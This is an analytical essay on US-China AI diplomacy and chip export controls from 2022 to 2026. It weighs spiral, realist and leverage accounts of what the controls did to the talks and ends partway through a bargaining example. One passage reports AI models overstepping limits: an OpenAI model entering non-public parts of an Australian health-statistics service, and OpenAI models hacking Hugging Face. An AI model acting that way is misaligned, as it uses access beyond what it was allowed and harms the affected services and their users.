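The first meeting came six months after the Woodside agreement. Sullivan and Wang prepared for it in Bangkok in January 2024. In April, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing to hold the first formal talks, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). The delegations met in Geneva on May 14.

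American officials said they wanted to exchange views and were not seeking a particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and described American technology protection policies as "not up for negotiation". Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the agreed agenda as AI's technical risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a category that left room for complaints.

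Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. They brought colleagues from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and the Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, both list five other Chinese bodies: the science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that American officials had expected the planning commission to share the lead, but the Chinese readout names only Yang as chair.

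The United States said it had explained its approach to AI safety, stressed AI's benefits for developing countries and raised concerns about misuse of the technology, including by China. China said it had called for the United Nations to lead global AI governance and objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. Neither government included the other's complaint in its own statement. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse of AI' by China*, covers both accounts.

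English translations of the Chinese objection differ in tone. Geopolitechs uses "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's website, uses "restrictions and repression".

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, gives a harsher account of the meeting. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he recalls that the United States sent leading technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that China treats safety talks as a way to get American technology.

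China's own readout confirms that its delegates complained. McGuire's contrast between experts and diplomats is less convincing. Four of the six Chinese bodies on the White House's list deal with technology or the economy, and one of the American delegation's two leaders came from the State Department. But the list doesn't show who spoke, and nobody has published a transcript, so McGuire may be right that diplomats did most of the talking.

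McGuire was in a position to know what happened, but he also has a stake in how people see it. If Beijing was never serious about AI safety, the controls did not prevent any cooperation. He and Chhabra had led the work of identifying the "chokepoints" in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. The Chinese delegates in Geneva therefore sat opposite one of the architects of the chip rules and officials from the department that enforces them, and very likely brought the rules up.

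A Geopolitechs commentary from the time gives better support for part of McGuire's argument. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance, but the North America department led this delegation. According to the commentary, this suggested that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with Washington and treated AI safety as secondary. The commentary also reported that the American experts wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while most of the Chinese experts were more concerned with China's right to develop AI and with where American export controls would stop.

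China attended the Geneva talks despite the controls, but discussion of them took up some of the meeting and they probably reduced goodwill. It is unclear how much more the delegations would have achieved without the controls, since Washington had not sought a concrete result. The talks also went ahead even though Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese goods the same day, including a quadrupling of the duty on electric vehicles, as The Diplomat reported.

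### From Geneva to Lima

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or decisions, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). A week later, China did not join the governments' statement at an AI summit in Seoul, although the Chinese AI developer Zhipu signed the companies' pledges. The controls do not obviously explain why China did not join, because the last major chip rule had been issued seven months earlier. In the same year, the two governments co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, although the resolutions committed neither to much.

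China Daily reported that Wang and Sullivan agreed in late August to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", but it had not taken place when Biden left office. Washington tightened its controls again in September, mainly on chipmaking tools and quantum technology, so a supporter of the spiral account could count the missing round as a delay. But the round never had a date, and the American election was ten weeks after the August agreement, so either government might have preferred to wait.

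The next step came in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Before the Geneva talks, the State Department was already pressing China and Russia to match the US pledge to do so, and The Diplomat noted that China had remained silent. In September, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, China declined to endorse a text containing a similar principle.

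A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He said only that the two sides now had this agreement and did not have it at Woodside.

The two governments' accounts of the Lima meeting agree almost word for word on AI and nuclear weapons but differ on technology controls. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) repeats that American measures protect national security without unduly limiting trade. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) reports that Xi told Biden not to use national security as a pretext for containing other countries.

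Xi objected to the controls and agreed to the nuclear statement in the same meeting. Beijing had gone from agreeing to talks at Woodside to accepting a stated norm, while Washington had only tightened the controls. This is the strongest evidence from this period that Chinese leaders can resent the controls and still expand cooperation.

However, Beijing gave up little by making this commitment. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The statement also only affirmed a need and did not promise anything, although the Carnegie Endowment history describes it as an agreement that neither country would ever let AI take over launch decisions. McGuire considers the statement sensible but a poor model for harder agreements, because he thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages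 of AI. The realist account predicts this kind of cooperation, which leaves the balance of power unchanged.

### The last two rules

The December rule came 16 days after the Lima meeting, and China banned metal exports within a day of the rule. Over two years, Beijing's responses had escalated from a legal complaint to licences for graphite and then to a ban aimed only at the United States. The apparent spiral was in trade, which the Commerce Ministry handles, and not in the AI talks. The Carnegie Endowment history suggests that the mineral restrictions were probably also a warning to the incoming Trump administration. It describes Beijing's response to earlier technology and investment restrictions in 2023 and 2024 as "comparatively subdued".

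The history also suggests why the administration was willing to act so late in its term. After the Democrats lost the November election, some officials felt freer to impose restrictions because they expected China, which was preparing for a trade war with Trump, to retaliate less. If Washington tends to impose controls when they will do little diplomatic harm, comparing the dates will understate the harm the same controls would do at a worse time.

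The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before Biden left office. China already could not buy the best chips directly, so the rule mainly affected its access through other countries. China's Commerce Ministry accused the US government of ignoring objections from the American technology industry, according to the Global Times (2025). Two days later, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, which had signed the Seoul safety pledges, to the Entity List.

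The US had a new president, Donald Trump, for nearly half of the 90 days after the December rule and almost all of the 90 days after the January rule. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes his government as "relatively lukewarm" about AI safety talks after he returned to office. The lack of talks in early 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the chip rules had made Beijing less willing to talk.

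### What did make Beijing suspend talks

Beijing does suspend talks when it wants to punish Washington, so its restraint over chips is more informative. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it stopped talks on military matters, climate and drugs, and fired missiles over the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. It also froze out the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, for about three months after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. Burns told the Carnegie Endowment that China "turns access on and off as punishment or reward".

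None of the four chip rules led to a comparable suspension. The simplest explanation is that Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do. Wang told Sullivan in May 2023, seven months after the first broad chip rule, that American policy on Taiwan was the biggest risk in the relationship. Even the arms sales did not end the AI dialogue. Wang agreed to a second round about six weeks after China suspended the nuclear talks.

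But Beijing may also choose which talks to suspend based on how much Washington wants them. The United States badly wanted military contacts and help against drugs. McGuire writes that it was China that had long sought a dialogue on AI safety. A government that uses such a dialogue to argue against the chip controls has little reason to boycott it in protest at them. If Beijing reasoned this way, we can infer little from its presence in Geneva about how far it trusted the United States.

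### How much the dates can prove

Only the October 2023 rule was a fair test of whether tightening controls makes Beijing cancel AI talks. In October 2022 there was no AI talk to cancel, and the last two of the four rules came just before a change of president. Suppose each tightening had a one-in-three chance of making Beijing call off an AI meeting. There would still be a two-in-three chance of seeing no cancellation in one fair test, and about a 20% chance of seeing none in four. The dates show that a tightening doesn't always lead to cancelled talks, but they are compatible with a considerable risk that it will.

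Cancellation is also a crude measure of the controls' effect on summits that officials have prepared for months. A chip rule issued a few weeks beforehand is unlikely to stop two presidents from meeting, but it might lead one of them to drop a proposal. To tell whether that happened, we would need to know which proposals each government considered and rejected. Washington excluded joint research before the Geneva talks began, and neither government publicly proposed a verified limit on AI. The controls may have discouraged more ambitious proposals, but American caution or the difficulty of verification could have done so without the controls.

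Downgrading is even harder to detect because Geneva was the first meeting of its kind, so there is no earlier Chinese delegation to compare with Yang's. Without the October 2023 rule, Beijing might have sent its arms control department, or it might have sent the same people.

Damage may also build up slowly. In a commentary published a week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that AI talks could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship. Resentment accumulated over several rules would not show within 90 days of any one of them. It might appear only when one government asked the other for a major concession, and neither did so on AI between 2022 and January 2025.

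## Comparing the dates of controls and talks, 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Donald Trump's second administration tightened the chip controls at least four times and loosened them three times. Unlike the Biden years, this period can therefore be used to check whether cooperation on AI improves after a loosening. China had also become more willing to retaliate, by restricting exports that American factories could not easily replace.

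The questions about each change are the same as in the table for 2022 to January 2025. "None existed" means that Beijing had no official AI talks with Washington to cancel.

| Change | Beijing's words and countermeasures | AI talks in the next 90 days | Next step in AI cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2025, tightening:** Nvidia's H20 chip needs a licence | Beijing was already retaliating against tariffs and added nothing specific to the chip | None existed | None that year |
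| **July 2025, loosening:** Washington promises H20 licences | The internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws | None existed | None that year |
| **September 29, 2025, tightening:** restrictions on listed companies extend to their affiliates | Ten days later China announced sweeping rare-earth controls | None existed | None that year |
| **November 10, 2025, loosening:** Washington suspends the affiliates rule for a year | China suspended its October controls in exchange | None existed | Agreement in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue |
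| **January 2026, loosening:** Washington will consider licences for the H200 | Chinese customs blocked the chips | None existed | The same agreement in May |
| **Early June 2026, tightening:** Washington closes chip "loopholes" | The Commerce Ministry protested but threatened nothing specific | No cancellation | First AI meeting on September 20, incident channel five days later |
| **November 16, 2026, tightening:** limits on remote access to chips | The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures | A round due in November had no announced date | Understanding on military AI on November 19, according to Washington |

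### The H20 and the tariff war

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. The chip scores about 2,400 for total processing performance, half the main threshold of 4,800, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence until Washington began requiring one in April 2025. At the time, the US and China were raising tariffs on each other's goods to well over 100%. China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare earths on April 4, before the H20 decision, so that restriction was not a response to it.

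Beijing had no AI talks to call off. The new US administration had little interest in AI safety agreements with anyone, which is a more obvious explanation than the controls. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign the governments' declaration, which China signed.

In May the two sides agreed in Geneva to lower most of the new tariffs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal also lists an end to Chinese retaliation and later talks on market access. But a day after the truce, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, and at the end of the month it restricted sales of chip-design software. China was slow to approve rare-earth exports, and American carmakers ran short of magnets. After the two sides met again in London in June, China promised faster approvals, and in July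 Washington lifted the software restriction and promised licences for the H20.

American officials said the H20 sales were part of this exchange, but China's Commerce Ministry said Washington had offered them on its own initiative. If the Americans were right, Beijing had won access to the chip by retaliating and had little reason to see goodwill in the sales. If the ministry was right, the loosening might have been a costly signal, but Beijing did not treat it as one. At the end of July, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible "back doors" in the H20. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the chip after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke dismissively of it on television. No AI talks followed in 2025.

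### What the rare-earth controls won

The affiliates rule of September 29, 2025 automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It was meant to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries, as they often could before, and it covered thousands of Chinese companies at once. Ten days before the rule, Trump and Xi had agreed by telephone to meet in South Korea.

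China's response of October 9 went much further than its earlier bans on metals. It required a Chinese licence even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, using the principle of the American foreign direct product rule against the United States and its allies. Trump responded to the controls by threatening to add a 100% tariff and cancel his summit with Xi, writing that there seemed to be no reason to meet.

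They met anyway, in Busan on October 30. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and took 10 percentage points off its tariffs on Chinese goods. In exchange, China suspended its October controls, promised to buy soybeans and agreed to drop its investigations of American chip companies. The White House also said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's Commerce Ministry at first announced only a one-year suspension of the October controls.

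Washington had therefore suspended a major export control in response to Chinese retaliation, something it had never done under Biden. But that rule was a month old, and the older limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools stayed in force.

The White House's later statements suggest that China did not fully deliver what the Americans thought it had promised. In May 2026, China agreed to address shortages of yttrium, scandium and other materials, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In September the White House was still working on rare earths "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels", according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Export controls can evidently damage American trust too, and an agreement on AI would need trust on both sides.

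AI safety had almost no part in any of this. Neither of the American fact sheets from 2025 contains a commitment on it. China's account of the Busan meeting listed AI among several fields in which the two countries could cooperate, but that led to nothing for half a year. The sharpest exchange of export controls in the period did no visible harm to AI talks because none were taking place.

### Permission to buy the H200

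In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026. An H200 has more than six times the processing performance of an H20, so on paper this was the largest loosening since the controls began.

Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or as many as 750,000 in total. None had shipped by the May summit in Beijing. In July an American trade official said very few had shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong combined, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. Two months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", which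 AsiaOne reports he attributed to China's attempt to build its own range of chips.

Yet looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests at the Washington summit in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Since China was turning away the H200, the best chip on offer, Xi may have wanted something else, such as better chips or the machines to make them. He may also object to the controls on principle. In either case, Beijing did not particularly want the H200, so we would not expect that concession to create much goodwill.

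### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. After the visit, China announced that the two governments would start an AI dialogue. The White House fact sheet mentions Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and North Korea, but not AI or chips. It calls the new Boards of Trade and Investment the "cornerstone" of the deal and limits the Board of Trade to non-sensitive goods.

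A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima (2026) found the same difference in how the two governments described the summit overall. The White House described it as a businesslike trade deal, while Beijing described it as the start of a relationship of "strategic stability" that would last for years. A Fudan University commentary (2026) fits Beijing's version. It judged that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

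Stan reports that the leaders discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, and that the US trade representative said they did not discuss chip controls. If that is right, Beijing agreed to AI talks without first raising its main complaint. This is some evidence against Chris McGuire's conclusion, drawn from the 2024 meeting in Geneva, that China uses such talks mainly to attack the controls. But the claim comes from an American official who had reason to show that Washington had conceded nothing on chips.

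### From June to the incident channel

The United States tightened its controls again within three weeks, moving to close what it called regulatory loopholes in the chip industry. On June 4 China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing the United States of having "repeatedly abused export controls" and urging it to correct its practices, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The ministry used its usual wording but left out its usual promise to take necessary measures.

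The dialogue survived. On July 24 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) describes a less friendly view, common among Chinese commentators, that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls further. These commentators still did not treat the expected tightening as a reason to refuse talks.

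The first meeting took place in New York on September 20, during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in a single sentence at the end. Even so, there was no sign of the delay or downgrading that the spiral account would predict. About four months passed between the May agreement and the meeting, compared with six between the Woodside summit and Geneva. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, whereas a department head from the Foreign Ministry had led the one in Geneva. But He Lifeng was there mainly for trade, so his rank exaggerates the importance Beijing gave to AI.

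Bessent had proposed the channel for AI incidents that could affect national security, although Trump resisted calls to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). When the Washington summit ended on September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing both the dialogue and the channel.

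The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two days later its spokesman still used the term "AI" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

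The two governments also described the wider relationship differently. In May the White House said it was based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) put "respect" before those two terms. The difference is small, but a government that feels the other is holding it back would care about that word.

The two governments differed on the substance of the November agenda. EconoTimes reports that Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced models before their release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither subject. By November 12 the two governments were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).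 If it takes place, that exchange will go somewhat further than official talks have so far, because each side would tell the other how it looks for dangerous abilities.

### China's own AI export controls

On October 16, 2026, three weeks after the summit, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's October report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It would also exempt technology that Chinese developers had already published. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that exporters would have to register the listed technologies in advance until a final list took effect.

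China seems to have drafted the rule more because it now has AI worth withholding than as a countermeasure. The draft came during a friendly period and would not cut off anything American companies depended on, and the Commerce Ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Both governments were restricting technology that might help the other while they planned talks about its dangers, as a realist would expect.

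### A threshold of about 760 chips

The American rule of November 16 limits what Chinese companies can rent abroad. Its threshold of 12 million applies to the combined score of all the chips to which a data centre gives them access. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both score about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The score is the same for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers because the chip processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. The limit would be roughly 330 chips for Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000. Training the 100-billion-parameter model described at the start would take about 17 days on 10,000 H200s, but more than seven months on 760.

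The rule counts linked data centres together, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Data centres already over the limit have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users, is exempt if the provider reports it. Separately, shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because the US government thinks traders in those countries are more likely to divert chips to China.

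A Chinese company on the approved list could therefore apply to buy 75,000 H200s for use in China, while its supplier abroad needed a licence to rent it about 1% as many. But Chinese customs blocked the purchases, and companies were using the rented chips. The November rule probably reduced Chinese developers' computing power more than the H200 decision had increased it.

### The protests of November 17 and the meeting of November 19

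Two Chinese ministries responded the next day. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry went a little further, warning that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

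The Commerce Ministry made a more direct threat than in its June statement, but it named no measure or date, made the threat conditional, and invited Washington to return to consultation. This suggests that Beijing had not decided on a response, or did not want to reveal one two days before a summit. Both ministries also complained that the rule departed from what the two sides had agreed. That is an accusation of bad faith, which matters more for trust than a complaint about lost business. Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in its statement.

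This rule is a better test than most because it came out on the day Trump left for Asia, whereas Biden's officials had chosen quiet moments for some of their rules. It followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggests that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the controls had been held back for diplomatic reasons until an American scandal ended the delay. The state of relations with Beijing does not explain why the rule appeared that week.

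According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. China's account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI and drug control (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Xi said that disagreements without an immediate solution should be "managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating". A simple spiral would predict the opposite response three days after controls were tightened, though Xi was also hosting a regional summit and had his own reasons to avoid a quarrel.

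Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offered another explanation in the same report. She said officials in Beijing attribute the latest curbs partly to divisions inside the administration, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump. Beijing would then perceive a smaller increase in hostility than the rule's text suggests, because it would blame one faction and not the president. But a president who cannot control his own departments is also a less reliable partner in an agreement.

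### What remained open in early December

China could easily retaliate by letting its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume. It had suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire later in November.

By November 17, the governments had also not announced a date for the November round of AI talks, and it is unclear whether the round took place before the end of the month. A delay would be weak evidence that the rule had done harm, because they had not announced a date before the rule either. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing linked the delay to chips, or if the round still had not happened by mid-February, when the 90-day test and the data-centre deadline both expire.

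Congress may tighten the controls further. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, according to ABC News. Senators have proposed having Congress review licences for advanced AI chips, having the Commerce Department track the chips, and requiring the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. On December 3, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and wanted Trump's approval. A law would be harder to trade away than a Commerce Department rule. A later loosening would also be more credible, since it would show that both Congress and the president supported the change.

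Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that at the summit they will have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. Garcia Herrero said Xi's team should "negotiate night and day" before Miami with the friendlier parts of the Trump administration.

### Did looser controls bring more cooperation?

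If controls reduce cooperation and the damage is reversible, steps forward should come sooner after a loosening than after a tightening. In 2025 and 2026, they came sooner after a tightening. The next agreement on AI came ten months after the promise of H20 licences, about six months after the suspension of the affiliates rule, and four months after the H200 decision. By contrast, the first AI meeting after the June 2026 tightening came in about three and a half months, and the Shenzhen understanding came three days after the November rule.

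All three advances on AI in 2026 came at or just before a meeting of the two presidents, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The timing of the summits explains these dates much better than the timing of the controls, so the dates don't show that pressure works better. Officials had been working on the September channel before the summit, and nobody could have negotiated the Shenzhen understanding from nothing in three days in response to a chip rule.

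The loosenings were also poor examples of the reassurance that the spiral account recommends. The H20 decision reversed a restriction that was only three months old, so Beijing had just seen how quickly access could change. Washington suspended the affiliates rule as part of a bargain, and only for a fixed period. The H200 decision came with a payment to the US Treasury. Beijing could think that Washington made all three decisions to get money or rare earths, and it had no reason to expect lasting access from them. In Copeland's theory, such loosenings should have little effect.

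The H200 case can't test whether more chips lead to more cooperation, because very few of the chips arrived. It does show that permission to buy a better chip neither produced AI talks within 90 days nor ended China's effort to do without American chips. A realist would predict roughly this, but would also have expected China to buy the chips while it could.

This record still offers some support for the spiral account. Talks on AI resumed only after the truce in Busan and the two loosenings of controls the following winter, not during the tariff war. If relations in general affect cooperation on AI, controls could reduce that cooperation by worsening relations, even when no single rule leads to a cancelled meeting. But the truce both lowered tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule, so we cannot tell which change helped.

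June 2026 adds a second fair case to the cancellation test, after October 2023. If the risk of cancellation in each case is one in three, as assumed before, the chance of no cancellation in two cases is 4/9, or about 44%. If the talks also continue after the November rule, the chance for three cases will be about 30%, so the record would still be quite compatible with that risk.

### Trade, friendship and stronger models

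The trade truce is probably the most important of the other causes, because the September AI talks would have been hard to arrange if the trade consultations had broken down. If the truce lapses in January, the AI meetings could stop, along with talks on everything else on the agenda.

The two sides also describe personal relations between their leaders as important. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Cooperation that depends on two people can survive a hostile rule from a government department, but it may not survive a change of president. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September agreements on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News.

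Alarm about stronger AI models best explains what the governments agreed on. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. That summer, according to Roytburg, OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 23, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. A channel for reporting serious incidents is an obvious response to such events, but not to chip rules or soybean purchases.

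The alarm did not make either government willing to limit AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Stan reports that Beijing had dismissed the industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. Neither government asked for a verified limit, so we cannot tell from these two years whether chip controls would have prevented one.

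## Judging whether pressure buys concessions

Supporters of the leverage account expect Beijing to refuse a verified limit on AI today, but think it would reconsider if it were clearly losing the AI race. Their argument depends on China's outside option, which is what it can expect without an agreement.

### McGuire's case for "maximum pressure"

McGuire makes the fullest case for pressure in the essay he wrote before the May 2026 Beijing summit. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration.

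McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using an AI model to make a biological weapon. In his view, they have no reason to accept a limit that would keep China in second place as long as they believe they can catch up and don't fear punishment for cheating. He concludes that Washington should take away their hope of catching up. He puts China eight months behind and estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. With a lead that large, he argues, Beijing would see American AI as a serious threat and would want even an agreement that restrained it only modestly. He argues that Beijing would also comply, because better models would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate.

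McGuire considers two alternatives and rejects both as gambles. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that a stronger China would behave well, or it could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. He would instead cut off the ways Chinese companies still benefit from American technology: buying chips legally, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them, and using American tools to make their own. The November 2026 rule closed much of the rental route.

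McGuire wants to keep export controls out of any talks on AI safety, so China could not get the controls lifted by signing an agreement. It would gain some restraint on American AI instead.

### Checking the figures

McGuire's estimate of eight months is close to others. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The gap can also shrink suddenly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models about six months earlier than many observers had expected, according to Fortune (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Companies choose which tests to publish,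 so these counts probably make K3 look stronger than it is.

The gap looks almost closed on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports a Stanford University finding that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance, though a difference of a few percent in test scores can take many months to make up.

McGuire also writes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Epoch AI's newer estimate is a little higher. It expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million this year, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be 3.8% of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 1% to 2%, which compares Huawei with all American production. McGuire's figure is therefore reasonable, and his argument would hardly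 change if the true figure were 4%.

However, the 2% covers only what China makes, and Chinese companies also use American chips. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell generation, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. This helps explain how a country with such a small share of production can be only seven or eight months behind. It also supports McGuire's point that closing the remaining routes would hurt.

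His estimate of 18 to 24 months is the least certain, because the essay gives no calculation for it. If the controls cut the pace of Chinese progress to half the American pace, China would fall a further six months behind each year. An eight-month gap would then reach 18 months after one year and eight months, and 24 months after two years and eight months. This would happen only if Washington kept the controls tight and China found no way around them throughout that time.

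### The Chatham House reply

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, disputes that chips are a lasting chokepoint. Growing demand makes smuggling profitable. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and DeepSeek built a highly competitive model under the controls. A country can benefit from AI by spreading good, cheap models through its economy, even if another country has the best one. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China use Chinese open models at similar rates, so Chinese companies can win American users while lagging behind the leading US labs.

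The commentary adds that American policy has been too erratic to support a strategy. Trump dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of the H200, while members of Congress pushed a bill to make companies verify where their chips are. Allies that make chips or chipmaking tools cannot plan around such changes. Beijing also has less reason to make concessions if the next reversal may give it the chips anyway.

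Chatham House still accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. It recommends more restrictions, including checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, so it does not support the view that loosening the controls would bring cooperation. But it also gives reasons to doubt that pressure on chips alone would weaken China's alternatives to cooperating for long.

### A bargaining example

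An example with invented numbers shows when pressure would help. Suppose an agreement on AI is worth 100 to the two countries together. Without an agreement, the United States gets 50 and China gets 30. The agreement creates a surplus of 100 − 50 − 30 = 20. If they split this equally, the United States ends up with 60 and China with 40.

China receives its 40 only if the United States keeps the agreement. Suppose China gets nothing if the United States breaks it, because China will have given up its own work in the meantime. If *t* is China's trust, signing is worth 40*t* and refusing is worth 30. China signs if 40*t* ≥ 30, so its trust must be at least 0.75.

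Now Washington tightens the controls and China's outside option falls to 10. The surplus grows to 40, so each side gets 20 more than it would without an agreement, and China's share is 30. China signs if 30*t* ≥ 10, which means trust must be at least 0.33. China gets a worse agreement than before but needs much less trust to accept it.

| Situation | China's outside option | China's share of the agreement | Trust China needs |
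|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tightening | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
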